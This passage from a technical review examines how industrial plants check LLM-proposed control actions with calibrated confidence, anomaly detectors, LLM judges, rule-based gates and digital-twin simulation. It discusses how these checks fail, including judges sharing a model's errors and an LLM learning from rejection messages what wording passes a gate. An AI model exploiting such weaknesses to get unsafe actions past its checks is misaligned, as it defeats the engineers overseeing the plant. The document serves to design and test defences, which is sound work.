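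The guarantee is also an average over all alarms. A system could meet a 90% target by handling every routine alarm correctly and missing every rare one. Bahi and Masrur measured a similar effect in their error detector, whose conformal threshold was set so that it would wrongly flag 5% of correct values. With one threshold for all values, the rate was 5.00% overall but ranged from 0.6% to 26.0% across six kinds of value. Using a separate threshold for each kind narrowed the range to 4.8–7.7%. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) likewise treats each type of decision in a mobile network separately, limiting how often the system acts and is wrong for each type.

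### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case is of the same kind as the calibration cases and any ordering of them is equally likely. A new fault violates this assumption. In Bahi and Masrur's network, a threshold set for 5% false alarms produced 5.07% in normal operation. When errors were injected, it produced 16.74% on the values that were still correct, because an error in one value disturbed the comparisons for the others. In question answering, *SConU* (2025) found error rates above the promised limit when test questions differed from the calibration questions. Filtering out the most unusual questions generally brought error rates back within the limit, but plant operators most need help with unusual cases.

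The controller can also violate the assumption by changing how the plant operates. Suppose engineers calibrate on alarms from years when operators kept the tank level between 1.5 and 2.5 m. If the LLM then holds the level at 2.8 m to store more water, its decisions have moved the plant outside the range of the calibration data. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), early work on conformal decisions avoided such problems by analysing a fixed batch of data.

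Bahi and Masrur measured the size of this effect in a system that detects and corrects faulty actions, leaving a safety margin below the voltage limit. They first calculated a 95% margin offline, using clean voltage estimates. In the running simulation, it covered the actual error in only 33.2% of corrected steps, since corrections tend to happen when the estimates are already poor. They then recalculated the margin from runs in which the system was making corrections, which made it nearly four times as wide. The new margin covered 95.6% of corrected steps on the test days, but only 84.0% during errors in the forecasts or voltage estimates. They advise repeating the calibration after any change to the network, the meters or the software agents.

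### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A plant can also check whether the readings resemble anything in its records before it relies on the LLM or its calibration. The usual method measures the distance between the current readings x and their historical average μ. One version is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where Σ describes how the readings normally vary together. A high inflow and a falling level might each be common, but the combination could mean a leak, and d would be large. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) uses a simpler rule for machines that process long rolls of material. It reports a problem when performance is more than two standard deviations from its baseline. A limit that tight can be noisy. A single normally distributed reading crosses it about 4.6% of the time, which would mean some 65 alarms a day with one check a minute.

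Other detectors learn what ordinary data look like. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and rebuilds data, and it usually rebuilds unfamiliar data badly. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that separate from the rest after few splits. Bahi and Masrur tested both on the agents' messages and the accompanying measurements. The autoencoder scored 0.672 on the language model's actions and the isolation forest scored 0.436, compared with 0.905 for the physics-based check. In the running simulation, they let 6.3 and 9.7 faulty actions per run reach the network, respectively.

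Learned checks also have trouble with errors that resemble normal data. Bahi and Masrur retrained the physics-based check eight times, leaving out one type of error each time. For six types this made little difference. For slow drifts the score fell from 0.902 to 0.237, and for old messages resent as new it fell from an already poor 0.174 to 0.043. The tank's partly blocked outlet is a similar case. If the prompt still gives the usual outflow, the inputs look familiar even though the proposal is unsafe.

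*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) reports that, in machinery diagnosis, scores computed only from a neural classifier's own output rarely expose its confident mistakes. Comparing the diagnosis with a physical constant still helped in high-confidence cases. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a component report "unknown" instead of a best guess when its input looks unfamiliar. The rest of the control system then needs a planned response to that output.

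### A second model as judge

In LLM-as-judge, a second model receives the proposal, the plant data and a list of criteria, and returns a verdict or a score. It can read free text and apply criteria that are hard to program. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025), Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues argue for combining several weighted measures and sending critical judgments to a person when the evaluators disagree.

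A second model misses errors that it shares with the first. Language models learn from overlapping text by similar methods, so a judge may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

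Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges and found them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, which matches the formula. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to fewer than five. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the whole panel because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted it.

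How much models' errors overlap depends on the task and how researchers count the overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a comparison of more than 350 models that agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some tests. Tan and colleagues found less overlap on open questions where one Qwen model repeated the same wrong answer. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. A detector they trained on the internal signals of both the original model and a second one caught more repeated errors than a detector that used the original alone. A judge from a different family is therefore a better choice than a second copy of the same model.

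All of these results come from question answering or general evaluation. Evidence from industrial tasks is thinner and less encouraging. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that handle equipment maintenance and found only moderate agreement between judges, at 0.456 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *OperAItor* (2026) found that LLM review worsened some outcomes in a simulated chemical plant.

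A second check of a different kind may share fewer errors with the LLM. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a clinical test in which a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87% of deliberately inserted faults and a rule-based checker caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, about what would be expected if their misses were independent.

Kim's process data show a similar benefit, though the LLMs used it poorly. The LLMs alone diagnosed 64.7% of cases correctly and the specialist classifier 83.3%. When the LLMs saw the classifier's answer and made the final decision, they reached 77.4%, worse than the classifier alone. They did not adopt 140 of its 295 useful corrections. Telling them to weigh both sources made them copy fewer of the classifier's mistakes but miss more of its corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly every correction but usually gave up its own right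 answer when the classifier was wrong, while Claude Opus 5.5 kept all its right answers and accepted no corrections.

A gate could instead accept a diagnosis only when the LLM and the classifier agree. Based on Kim's counts, at least 88% of the accepted diagnoses would be right and at least 38% of cases would go to a person. Kim chose a classifier that made enough errors to study, so a better one would probably reduce both the mistakes and the referrals.

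## Checking a proposed action against fixed rules

A gate can also check a proposal without using a language model, by comparing it with facts and limits that engineers have written down, such as which pumps exist and how fast each one may run. These checks are deterministic, so the same proposal, readings and rules always give the same result. They are also easy to audit, because each rejection can be traced to a particular rule. However, they cover only the dangers that someone thought to write a rule for.

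### The tank proposal in a rule-based gate

Suppose the pump in the tank example is supplying 0.4 m³ per minute when the LLM proposes raising the inflow to 0.9. The gate first parses the proposal, which must follow a strict format with separate fields for the command, equipment, value and unit. In *OperAItor*, which tests LLM agents on a simulated reactor and distillation column, a plan may contain at most three commands. The main commands change a setpoint or the production rate, start a standby pump, or operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling. The format has no command for changing a trip limit or bypassing the SIS, so a proposal to do either fails at this step.

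Next, the gate looks up the equipment to check that it exists and can be actuated. An LLM might name a second inlet pump that does not exist, or try to "set" the level sensor, which cannot be actuated. The tank's pump passes both checks.

The gate then checks the numbers, starting with the unit. If the flow controller worked in cubic metres per hour, with a range of 0 to 60, it would accept "0.9" without a unit and deliver a sixtieth of the intended flow. In cubic metres per minute, the intended unit, 0.9 is within the pump's range of 0 to 1.0. The increase of 0.5 also passes if engineers allow the flow to change by up to 0.6 at a time.

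The next checks cover interlocks and the operating mode. An interlock is a fixed condition that blocks or forces an action, such as stopping the pump when the level reaches 3.0 m. The level is 2.8 m, so this interlock is inactive. Some actions are acceptable only in certain modes. For example, *OperAItor*'s rules forbid setpoint changes in the emergency mode that follows a plant trip. The tank is in normal operation, so the proposal also passes these checks.

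The gate must also account for how much authority the LLM has. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels. An advisory model may recommend checks or call for help but may not instruct equipment directly. A supervised model may propose limited corrections for a person to approve. A constrained autonomous model may propose actions within a set list of commands and an operating envelope. Authority can shrink during an episode, for instance when sensor data become unreliable, but the model cannot expand it by claiming that the situation requires more. Plants can raise the level in stages. According to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*, Evonik and Siemens are starting new functions in advisory mode before allowing closed-loop action "within defined safety boundaries".

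Finally, the proposal must cite evidence. In *OperAItor*, software builds a trusted record of measurements, alarms and pump states, and the gate checks the LLM's citations against it. The LLM's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a deployed maintenance adviser with a related check, a rule-based loop that suppresses conclusions the data do not support. The tank proposal cites the true level and the true outflow, so it also passes this check.

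The gate therefore accepts the proposal. The tank now gains 0.5 m³ of water per minute, so the level rises by 0.25 m per minute and reaches the 3.0 m limit in 48 seconds. Every check returned a correct result, but none of them calculated how the level would change.

The same thing happened in a simulated run of *OperAItor* that had only format and range checks. A drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking, and the agent lowered the drum's level setpoint within the permitted range, so the controller withdrew more liquid. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened.

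A better rule for the tank would use the current level h and the time Δt until the next check:

inflow ≤ outflow + A·(h_max − h)/Δt

where A is the tank's cross-section and h_max is the limit. With one minute between checks, the highest acceptable inflow is 0.8 m³ per minute, and with five minutes it is 0.48. Both would reject 0.9. This is still a fixed rule, but it contains a small model of the tank, and few pieces of equipment are simple enough for one line of arithmetic. It also needs the true outflow, so a partly blocked outlet could defeat it.

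The gate should log every verdict. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* recommends recording each proposal with the information the LLM received, the verdict and the outcome. When the gate rejects a proposal, a specific reason, such as "0.9 exceeds the limit of 0.48 for a five-minute interval", helps the LLM correct it more than a bare rejection does.

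### Searching the plant's diagram

A gate for one tank can work from a short equipment list. A gate for a whole plant also needs data on how the equipment is connected, because closing one valve can starve a pump several units away. The piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) shows these connections. Alimin, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) developed software that turns P&IDs in a standard data format, DEXPI, into graphs, with equipment and instruments as nodes and the connections between them as links. They built it so that people could ask questions about a diagram in ordinary language, but a checking program can use the same kind of graph to trace everything downstream of a valve.

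In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Daniel Schall presents a four-layer architecture that confines the LLM to the Monitor layer, where it can observe the plant and propose actions but cannot carry them out. Software combines control-system states, measurements over time, the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) and the operating procedures into a single text for the LLM. Separate deterministic components verify each proposal and execute the accepted ones.

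The software verifies a proposal by searching the P&ID graph. It checks that every equipment tag exists, that the item can be actuated, and that the proposal is consistent with the fail state, which is the position a valve takes when it loses air or power. It also traces the effects on downstream equipment. Each scenario has its own list of forbidden actions.

Schall tested the system on five synthetic scenarios, three from the Tennessee Eastman process and two, PolyReactor and Dryer, from outside that benchmark. In an error-injection test with 43 crafted proposals, the gate caught every error of the kinds it was built to detect. Schall then ran LLMs 50 times. They proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario, and the gate again caught every invalid proposal in the categories it covered.

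The LLM results are good evidence that a gate is necessary. The perfect detection score is harder to interpret because it applies only to what Schall calls "covered failure modes", which are errors that the graph search can find and actions on the scenario's forbidden list. If the gate rejects an action that engineers put on the list, the test confirms that the software applies the list correctly. That is worth confirming because software often contains mistakes, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous proposals match no rule.

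The gate would probably accept the tank proposal, because the pump exists, it can be actuated, and its pipe leads to the tank as the designers intended. The gate would reject the proposal only if the forbidden list included raising the inflow when the tank's level is high.

The sample of 43 proposals is also small. Even if they had been chosen at random from all bad proposals, a gate that caught every one could still have a true miss rate of almost 7% (at 95% confidence). The detection score also doesn't measure how often a gate rejects good proposals, so a gate that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

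### The ADMIT gates

Misra and colleagues published ADMITBench (ADMIT stands for Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions) in August 2026 to evaluate the actions that industrial LLMs recommend, separately from their diagnoses. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling but recommend an action that relies on a suspect flow reading or exceeds the model's authority. A model that cannot identify the fault may still sensibly recommend holding the plant steady, verifying a measurement or calling an engineer, all of which ADMITBench treats as valid actions.

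The LLM must submit an action record containing the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks it has made, its confidence and a recovery plan. Software then passes the record through a sequence of tiers.

| Tier | What it examines | Effect of failure |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete, and do its references match the plant profile? | Ineligible |
| T1 | Is the evidence available, current and consistent with the plant's state? | Ineligible |
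| T2 | Does the record address the relevant hazard, or escalate? | Ineligible |
| T3 | Do authority, procedure and operating conditions permit the action? | Ineligible |
| T4 | Are the predicted physical consequences acceptable? | Ineligible |
| T5 | How useful is the action compared with other eligible ones? | Lower ranking |
| T6 | Can a reviewer reconstruct the verdict? | Noted for audit |

T4 can use a simulation, while the tiers before it rely on fixed checks of the record. A record that passes T0 to T4 receives a score,

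0.15·s₁ + 0.15·s₂ + 0.20·s₃ + 0.30·s₄ + 0.20·s₅

where each s is a mark from 0 to 1 for the tier with that number. The score applies only after the gates, so a strong result in one tier cannot make up for failure in another. If ADMITBench simply averaged the marks, an action with no valid evidence but full marks elsewhere would score 0.85. Instead, it gets no score and stays out of the ranking.

Misra and colleagues supply profiles for two plants, a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column, but no results for any model. The available results come from an offline test on 20 fault scenarios in *OperAItor*, whose two authors also helped write ADMITBench. The gates admitted all 20 records from a reference policy that chose the admissible action with the largest predicted safety margin, or escalated if it found none. The gates blocked only 12 of 20 proposals designed to be inadmissible.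 Of the 12 blocked, four tried to bypass a protective function, six requested blowdown (an emergency release of gas) or emergency cooling without the required evidence, and two skipped steps in the procedure for changing a setpoint.

The other eight give a false admission rate of 40%, although *OperAItor* presents the test as an illustration, not an estimate of safety performance. The two tests used different proposals, so Schall's perfect score doesn't mean that Schall's gate is better. The contrast shows how much a detection rate depends on which bad proposals the testers choose.

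*OperAItor* also used the gates during simulated operation, where their effect on plant stops varied with the language model. Many commands were rejected not for the physical action itself but because the LLM had left out procedure steps, put them in the wrong order or cited evidence absent from the trusted record. It could sometimes fix these faults and resubmit the same command. This is reasonable if the missing step was a real check, such as confirming that a sensor works. But an LLM can also learn from the rejection message what to write, so the gate needs its own evidence that the check took place.

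This record-keeping takes time. In *OperAItor*, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano took an average of 28 seconds per decision with gates T0 to T3, compared with 8 seconds without validation, and used about five times as many tokens. Much of the increase probably came from the extra planning, the longer records and the resubmissions. The fault-tolerant control tutorial describes rule-based checks as adding almost no overhead, which is true of the rules themselves.

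### Checking against a plant ontology

A P&ID shows how equipment is connected but usually not which valves should be open at each stage of a batch. An ontology can hold both. It is a formal vocabulary of things and their relations, which engineers fill in for a particular plant. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) used an ontology called CPSMod, which links a plant's equipment to its functions, its operating states, the equations for its behaviour and its known faults. Given a failed pump, software can therefore find the operating states that remain possible and list the equipment each one requires.

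In one system, an LLM agent chooses a route to a safe operating state and another turns it into commands. A simulation predicts the result, which deterministic software checks against interlocks, operating envelopes and limits on how fast and how often equipment may move. If the agents find no acceptable plan in time, the safety system takes over.

Vyas and colleagues tested this in simulations of two plants. The first was a laboratory mixing plant with four tanks, where the agents had to switch the right pumps and valves on and off. The agents used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025. GPT-4.1-mini made no errors in the mixing plant. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in all ten runs for three of the five faults, but in only five of ten when a pump was degraded and six of ten when a sensor was faulty.

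With the degraded pump, the model never left out an actuator that the ontology required, but 71 of its 184 activations were extra because it kept turning on the main pump as well. Including the correct list in the prompt therefore did not stop the model from adding to it. Vyas and colleagues recommend restricting the command format to the actuators allowed for the chosen state. The gate could then reject the extra pump at the first step, without a simulation.

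That restriction would not have helped in the faulty-sensor case, where the older model often chose a bypass route when the normal route was still usable, and then issued the correct commands for the bypass. A gate that only compared the commands with the plan would have accepted them.

The second plant was a stirred-tank reactor, where the agents adjusted setpoints for temperature, level and inflow. The system had to rely on simulation because an ontology can record the permitted range of each setpoint, but cannot by itself establish whether the reactor can reach a temperature within that range with its cooling valve partly closed.

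### Who writes the rules

Plant engineers have to supply or approve the rules in all of these systems. The fault-tolerant control tutorial calls building this plant knowledge the main burden of deployment. Engineers have to collect diagrams, interlock lists, operating limits and fault catalogues, then translate them into one vocabulary. They can reuse the vocabulary at another plant, but they have to collect the facts again.

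The knowledge graph in *OperAItor* contains 680 nodes and 1,157 relations, even though the simulated plant has only one reactor and one distillation column. *OperAItor* generated the ADMIT profile from the same definitions as the simulator, which keeps the rules consistent with the plant. An operating site lacks this large advantage because it has to work from drawings and lists of different ages, some of which may no longer match the equipment.

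Misra and colleagues caution that a deterministic verdict rests on human engineering judgements that may be wrong, even though the software will reproduce it exactly. They recommend that engineers review each profile and record the source and reason for every rule.

LLMs could take over some of the writing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, used one to turn a machine-safety standard, ISO 13849, into a condition that a computer can test. Their application was a robot working near people, which has to stop before a person reaches it. They prompted the LLM to act as a senior safety expert and identify the relevant quantities. The resulting condition was

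d ≥ v_max·T_stop + 1.5·d_brake

where d is the distance between person and robot, v_max is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, T_stop is the delay before the stop signal and d_brake is the robot's braking distance. At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a braking distance of 0.2 m, the minimum separation is 0.5 m.

As with PLC code, the LLM works only at the design stage, and any mistake it makes stays in the finished rule. If it had left out the braking term, the robot would always apply a minimum of 0.2 m. The values also need checking, because the delay and braking distance are specific to each robot and do not appear in a general standard.

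For these reasons, Huang and colleagues have engineers verify the translated conditions. They note that many earlier translation systems also need people to review and correct the output, and that the wording of the prompt can affect the result. It helps if engineers write test cases before they see the LLM's formula, including distances that the condition must reject. It also helps to use one model to write the rules and another to propose the actions.

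### When a rule is missing, outdated or too strict

The effect of a missing rule depends on the gate's default. If the gate accepts everything except actions on a forbidden list, a gap in the list lets a dangerous proposal through. If it accepts only actions on a permitted list, a gap blocks a proposal that might have been useful. Permitted lists are usually safer for equipment and commands, which are limited in number, but they work less well for combinations of plant conditions. The tank proposal, for example, passed because a permitted list allowed any inflow between 0 and 1.0.

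Rules become outdated when the plant changes. Suppose engineers fit a new pipe to the side of the tank and lower the safe level from 3.0 m to 2.9 m. If nobody updates the gate, it will keep accepting proposals that flood the pipe and log each one as passed. Version 1.1 of *OperAItor*'s simulator, for example, changed the range of a steam valve and some setpoint limits, so a gate written for version 1.0 could be wrong for version 1.1. Misra and colleagues give each plant profile a version number and limit every verdict to that version. This helps an investigator identify which rules were in force, but someone still has to notice that the plant has changed.

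A rule that is too strict can also be dangerous. Suppose the tank's pump is running at 0.9 m³ per minute when the LLM correctly proposes stopping it. If the gate allows the flow to change by only 0.1 each minute, it will reject the proposal. Reducing the flow at the permitted rate would bring the level to 3.0 m after one minute and over the limit in the next. A rate limit meant to prevent sudden increases should therefore let the pump stop at once.

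Rejecting a proposal also leaves the original problem unsolved. After four unsuccessful attempts, the ADMIT gates in *OperAItor* send no new command, and the plant continues with its existing controllers and safety functions. That is harmless if those controllers can compensate for the fault. But if a feed pump has failed and the gates reject the command to start the standby pump because the record omitted a procedure step, the plant runs without feed until someone else acts.

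## Simulating a proposed action before it is executed

The fixed rules accepted an inflow of 0.9 m³ per minute because none of them calculated how far the water would rise. A simulation can predict the water level in the tank, and also the behaviour of equipment too complicated for one line of arithmetic. The gate copies the current state of the plant into a digital twin, applies the proposal to the copy and runs the simulation faster than real time. It then compares the whole predicted trajectory with the plant's limits before any equipment moves.

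### Copying the plant and running it forward

For the tank, the twin calculates the level h in small time steps,

h(t + Δt) = h(t) + (inflow − outflow)·Δt/A

where A is the cross-section. With the proposed inflow, the simulated level crosses the 3.0 m limit after 48 seconds. The gate rejects the proposal and substitutes a safe action, such as keeping the present inflow of 0.4. If the twin also includes the interlock that stops the pump at 3.0 m, the simulated level will stop there too. The gate therefore has to count a simulated trip as a failure, or it will accept proposals that rely on the safety equipment.

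The word "twin" is used for simulations with different degrees of connection to the plant. Vyas and colleagues use a common distinction in which a digital model has no automatic link to the plant, a digital shadow receives plant data automatically, and a digital twin exchanges data in both directions. A gate needs at least a digital shadow's automatic data feed, because a simulation that starts from an outdated level will give the wrong time to overflow.

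*Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024) was an early proposal to check an LLM's actions this way. Its first experiment only switched a small heater on and off, without a separate digital twin. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) tested the full arrangement on a simulated mixing plant with a clogged pipe, where the right response was to increase the pump's power. Given a plain-text description of the plant, GPT-4o produced all 15 expected actions.

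However, the check in their published algorithm can delay an unsafe action but cannot stop it. If the LLM runs out of attempts without passing the check, the software sends the last proposed action to the plant anyway. The framework they describe calls for a safety system at that point, but the algorithm for the experiment does not include one.

Besides checking that a trajectory stays within limits, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* suggests checking how long the plant takes to reach a safe state, whether the recovery lasts, and whether any actuator reaches the end of its range. In *OperAItor*, a proposal passes the twin's main test only if the disturbed variables return to acceptable values within a 30-minute simulation and stay there for at least two minutes. The plant must also avoid a trip and any new high-priority alarm. In one series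 of runs with GPT-5 nano, the first proposal passed this test in only 3% of decisions.

A test this strict could block every useful action after a serious fault, because there may be no action that restores normal operation. The twin in *OperAItor* therefore also simulates doing nothing. If no proposal achieves full recovery, the gate can accept one that does better than doing nothing, for example by delaying a trip. The system then decides again ten minutes later.

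This helped with the leaking drum, where an LLM without a simulation had made the plant stop sooner. With the twin, the system reduced throughput and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The column then needed less liquid from the drum, which stayed full enough until the leak ended.

Simulation takes time, though. With GPT-5 nano, it took about 117 of the 147 minutes that the twin-checked system spent on decisions, which averaged 118 seconds each. The benchmark paused the plant during these calculations, but in a running plant the delay could matter, since one of the benchmark's pump failures stops the plant in about seven minutes if nobody responds.

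### A language model against model-predictive control

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* reports the most detailed test of a simulation gate. A distillation column boils a liquid mixture so that the lighter component leaves at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. Rosenthal's simulated column has 40 stages and is specified to produce a top product with 99% light component and a bottom product with 1%. The experiment compared four configurations with the same column, level controls and disturbances.

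| Configuration | Source of the composition targets | Controller that pursues them |
|---|---|---|
| PID | Fixed specification | PID loops |
| MPC | Fixed specification | Linear MPC |
| LLM | LLM, every five minutes | The same linear MPC |
| Gated LLM | LLM, if the gate accepts | The same linear MPC |

The last three use the same MPC, so any difference between the second and third comes from the LLM, and any difference between the third and fourth comes from the gate. The LLM was DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

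Rosenthal tested the LLM and the MPC on two tasks at 16 operating points, each with a different feed rate and composition. In the first task, the column started with actuator settings meant for the normal feed and had to reach its specification with the new feed. In the second, it started on specification and had to stay there when the feed changed. The main score was the 95th percentile of the accumulated composition error, the value that only the worst 5% of runs exceed.

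The LLM did better than MPC on the first task, with an error of 58.6 compared with 162, a ratio of 0.36. It did much worse on the second, with an error of 3.90 compared with 0.38, about ten times as large, and the upper confidence limit of the ratio was 16. Rosenthal attributes this to linear MPC's reliance on a straight-line approximation of the column. The approximation is poor far from the specification, where an LLM can help by changing the targets, but it works well near the specification, so the LLM can improve little there.

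DeepSeek's win on the first task is weaker evidence than its loss to model predictive control (MPC) on the second. It failed to complete about 416 of its 800 runs on the first task, so its score there probably reflects mainly the easier cases. The comparison also left out nonlinear MPC, and including it might have removed DeepSeek's advantage. When Rosenthal repeated the experiment with a Nemotron model, it completed only 33 of 800 runs on the first task. On the second, it completed 653 and, like DeepSeek, did worse than MPC, with an error 1.7 to 2.0 times as large.

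In a smaller test at the normal operating point, Rosenthal let the LLM set targets for the PID loops instead. The loops performed worse on all four feed disturbances than they did with fixed targets. These results are a good reason to leave the LLM out when the aim is to keep a column at a known operating point.

### How well the gate contained the failures

Each time the LLM proposed new targets, Rosenthal's gate copied the column and simulated the next 30 minutes, or six of the LLM's decision cycles. The simulation held the proposed targets and the current feed constant while the MPC worked normally. The gate then tested the trajectory against nine constraints, which covered the purity of both products, the amounts of liquid in the condenser and reboiler, physically possible compositions and flows, and actuator ranges.

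If the trajectory broke any constraint, or if the simulation failed, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last targets it had accepted. If it had not accepted any, the run ended. The gate also logged the margin for all nine constraints, so an engineer could see which one the trajectory broke and by how much.

The gate reduced error most at the operating point where the LLM had misread its ambiguous prompt and let the targets follow the drifting product. After a 20% rise in feed flow, the gate cut the 95th-percentile error there from 11.5 to 0.77 and the median from 6.40 to 0.49. At a second operating point with a similar drift, it cut the 95th-percentile error from 9.48 to 0.60.

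These are large improvements over the unprotected LLM. But MPC alone had an error of about 0.38 on this kind of task across the whole grid, so the gated LLM still seems to have performed worse than MPC without an LLM.

The gate also let the drift begin, because it simulates only one target at a time and the danger comes from the sequence. Suppose the LLM raises its target for the light component in the bottom product from 1% to 1.5%, and five minutes later to 2%. Either target, held for 30 minutes, would keep the column below the 3% limit, so the gate accepts both. In the actual runs, the early proposals passed with positive margins on all nine constraints, and the gate blocked the drift only when the simulated column crossed a limit.

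By then the substitute action, which was the last accepted target, had also drifted well away from the specification, so the gate could hold the column inside its limits but could not bring it back to the specification. Rosenthal found that the column did not recover to within 0.001 of the specification during the one-hour runs, with or without the gate. In a first evaluation, 7 of the gate's 48 blocks at the two drifting operating points were of attempts by the LLM to return to the specification. A repeat had no such cases among 47 blocks, so this may be uncommon.

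A fixed rule could stop this drift sooner by limiting how far the targets may move in total from the operator's specification. However, a tight limit would also restrict the retargeting that helped the LLM in the first task.

### A target that lies on a safety limit

The gate's upper limit on the light component in the top product caused 534 of its 590 interventions, and these had nothing to do with drift. The limit was 99%, the same as the product specification. After several kinds of disturbance, the MPC settled above the specification by between 0.00004 and 0.0006 as a fraction. The gate allowed an excess of only 0.000001 for rounding errors, so it blocked targets that matched the specification exactly.

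The LLM had behaved well without a gate at an operating point with 20% less feed than normal. With the gate, the column was above the limit within 0.1 minutes of the start of the simulation, so the gate rejected the first proposal, which was the specification itself. It had no earlier target to substitute, so all 50 runs ended at the first decision.

The same overlap had an unexpected benefit at the normal operating point. In three of the five scenarios, the gate blocked 11 of the LLM's 12 proposals and substituted the specification each time, so the LLM had almost no influence on the column. As a result, the error was equal to or lower than without the gate. After a 20% fall in feed, for example, it was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without. Of the 590 interventions across all the tests, 318 replaced an off-specification target, 221 replaced the specification with itself, and 51 ended a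 run.

The obvious remedy is to set the target inside the limit by more than the controller's usual overshoot. For this column, a target of 98.9% would leave a margin of 0.001, which is larger than any overshoot Rosenthal measured. Rosenthal recommends making this change first but did not test it. Engineers therefore need to choose the specification, the safety limits and the gate's tolerance together.

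The gate's interception rate was 100% by definition, because Rosenthal labelled a proposal unsafe when the gate's own simulation showed a broken constraint, and the gate blocked every such proposal. Recalculating the labels for all 1,839 proposals confirmed that the software had applied this rule consistently, but could not reveal dangerous proposals that the simulation had passed. The first steps of the drift were wrongly admitted in practice, yet they count as correct decisions in this rate. Rosenthal acknowledges this limitation.

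The study is a single-author preprint on one simulated column, and its gate results come from one LLM. Its explanations for the drift and the overlapping limit are clear enough that similar failures seem likely elsewhere, but the error figures could be very different on another plant.

### When the twin no longer matches the plant

Both Rosenthal and *OperAItor* used a copy of the simulated plant as the twin, so it had the right equations, the right starting state and every active fault. In the drum example, the twin contained the leak whether or not the LLM had diagnosed it correctly. At a real plant, someone would have to find the leak and estimate its size before a simulation could include it. The starting state is also harder to obtain at a real plant, because Rosenthal's column has 82 state variables and a real column has sensors for only some of them.

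Suppose debris has just partly blocked the outlet, halving the tank's outflow to 0.2 m³ per minute, but the twin still uses 0.4. The LLM proposes keeping the inflow at 0.4. The twin predicts a constant level of 2.8 m however long the simulation runs, but the real level rises by 0.1 m per minute and reaches the limit in two minutes.

*Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) presents a method for detecting changes like this. The method continually compares the twin's predictions with measurements from normal operation, using standard metrics such as the root-mean-square error. When the two diverge, it re-estimates the model's parameters from recorded data. Mertens and Denil demonstrated the method on a gantry crane of the kind used in ports.

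This comparison covers only conditions the plant has been in, because operators cannot run dangerous experiments on working equipment. A twin might match the tank well for years at levels around 2 m and still be wrong near the rim. The comparison can also reveal a problem late. According to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), prediction errors may grow only after the plant has changed, especially when the change is gradual.

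The gate can also keep checking after it accepts a proposal. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* recommends comparing the predicted trajectory with the real one while a slow action is under way. With the blocked outlet, the real level would be 5 cm above the prediction after 30 seconds. If that difference triggers an alarm, 90 seconds remain to stop the pump. The comparison works for the tank because the error appears before the level reaches the limit. It would be much less useful for an action that cannot be undone, such as adding the wrong ingredient to a batch.

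Updating the twin can reduce the mismatch considerably. *Darpan* (2026) measured this for networks of computers, not process plants. The experiment put extra load on the processors and network without giving the prediction methods this information. After these changes, a twin that kept its original model had an average error of 79.1%, compared with 20.3% for one that updated itself. A simple estimate from the last eight runs did nearly as well, at 23.9%. Both of the better methods needed new observations after each change, and there may not be time to collect them when a plant is close to a limit.

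An update can also make a twin worse. If the tank's level sensor starts to read low, for instance, an automatic update could change the outflow in the model to fit the false readings. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) notes that there are still few methods for checking an updated model during operation. One precaution is to run the old and updated models side by side and use the updated one for decisions only after it has passed validation.

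More checks will not help if they all depend on the same wrong model. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) makes this point about a system that sorts surgical instruments, and calls for tests with known errors in the simulation. An equivalent test for the tank would deliberately give the twin the wrong outflow and count how many unsafe proposals the gate accepts. Without such a test, the results from Rosenthal and *OperAItor* show only how their gates perform with a perfect model, which no real plant has.

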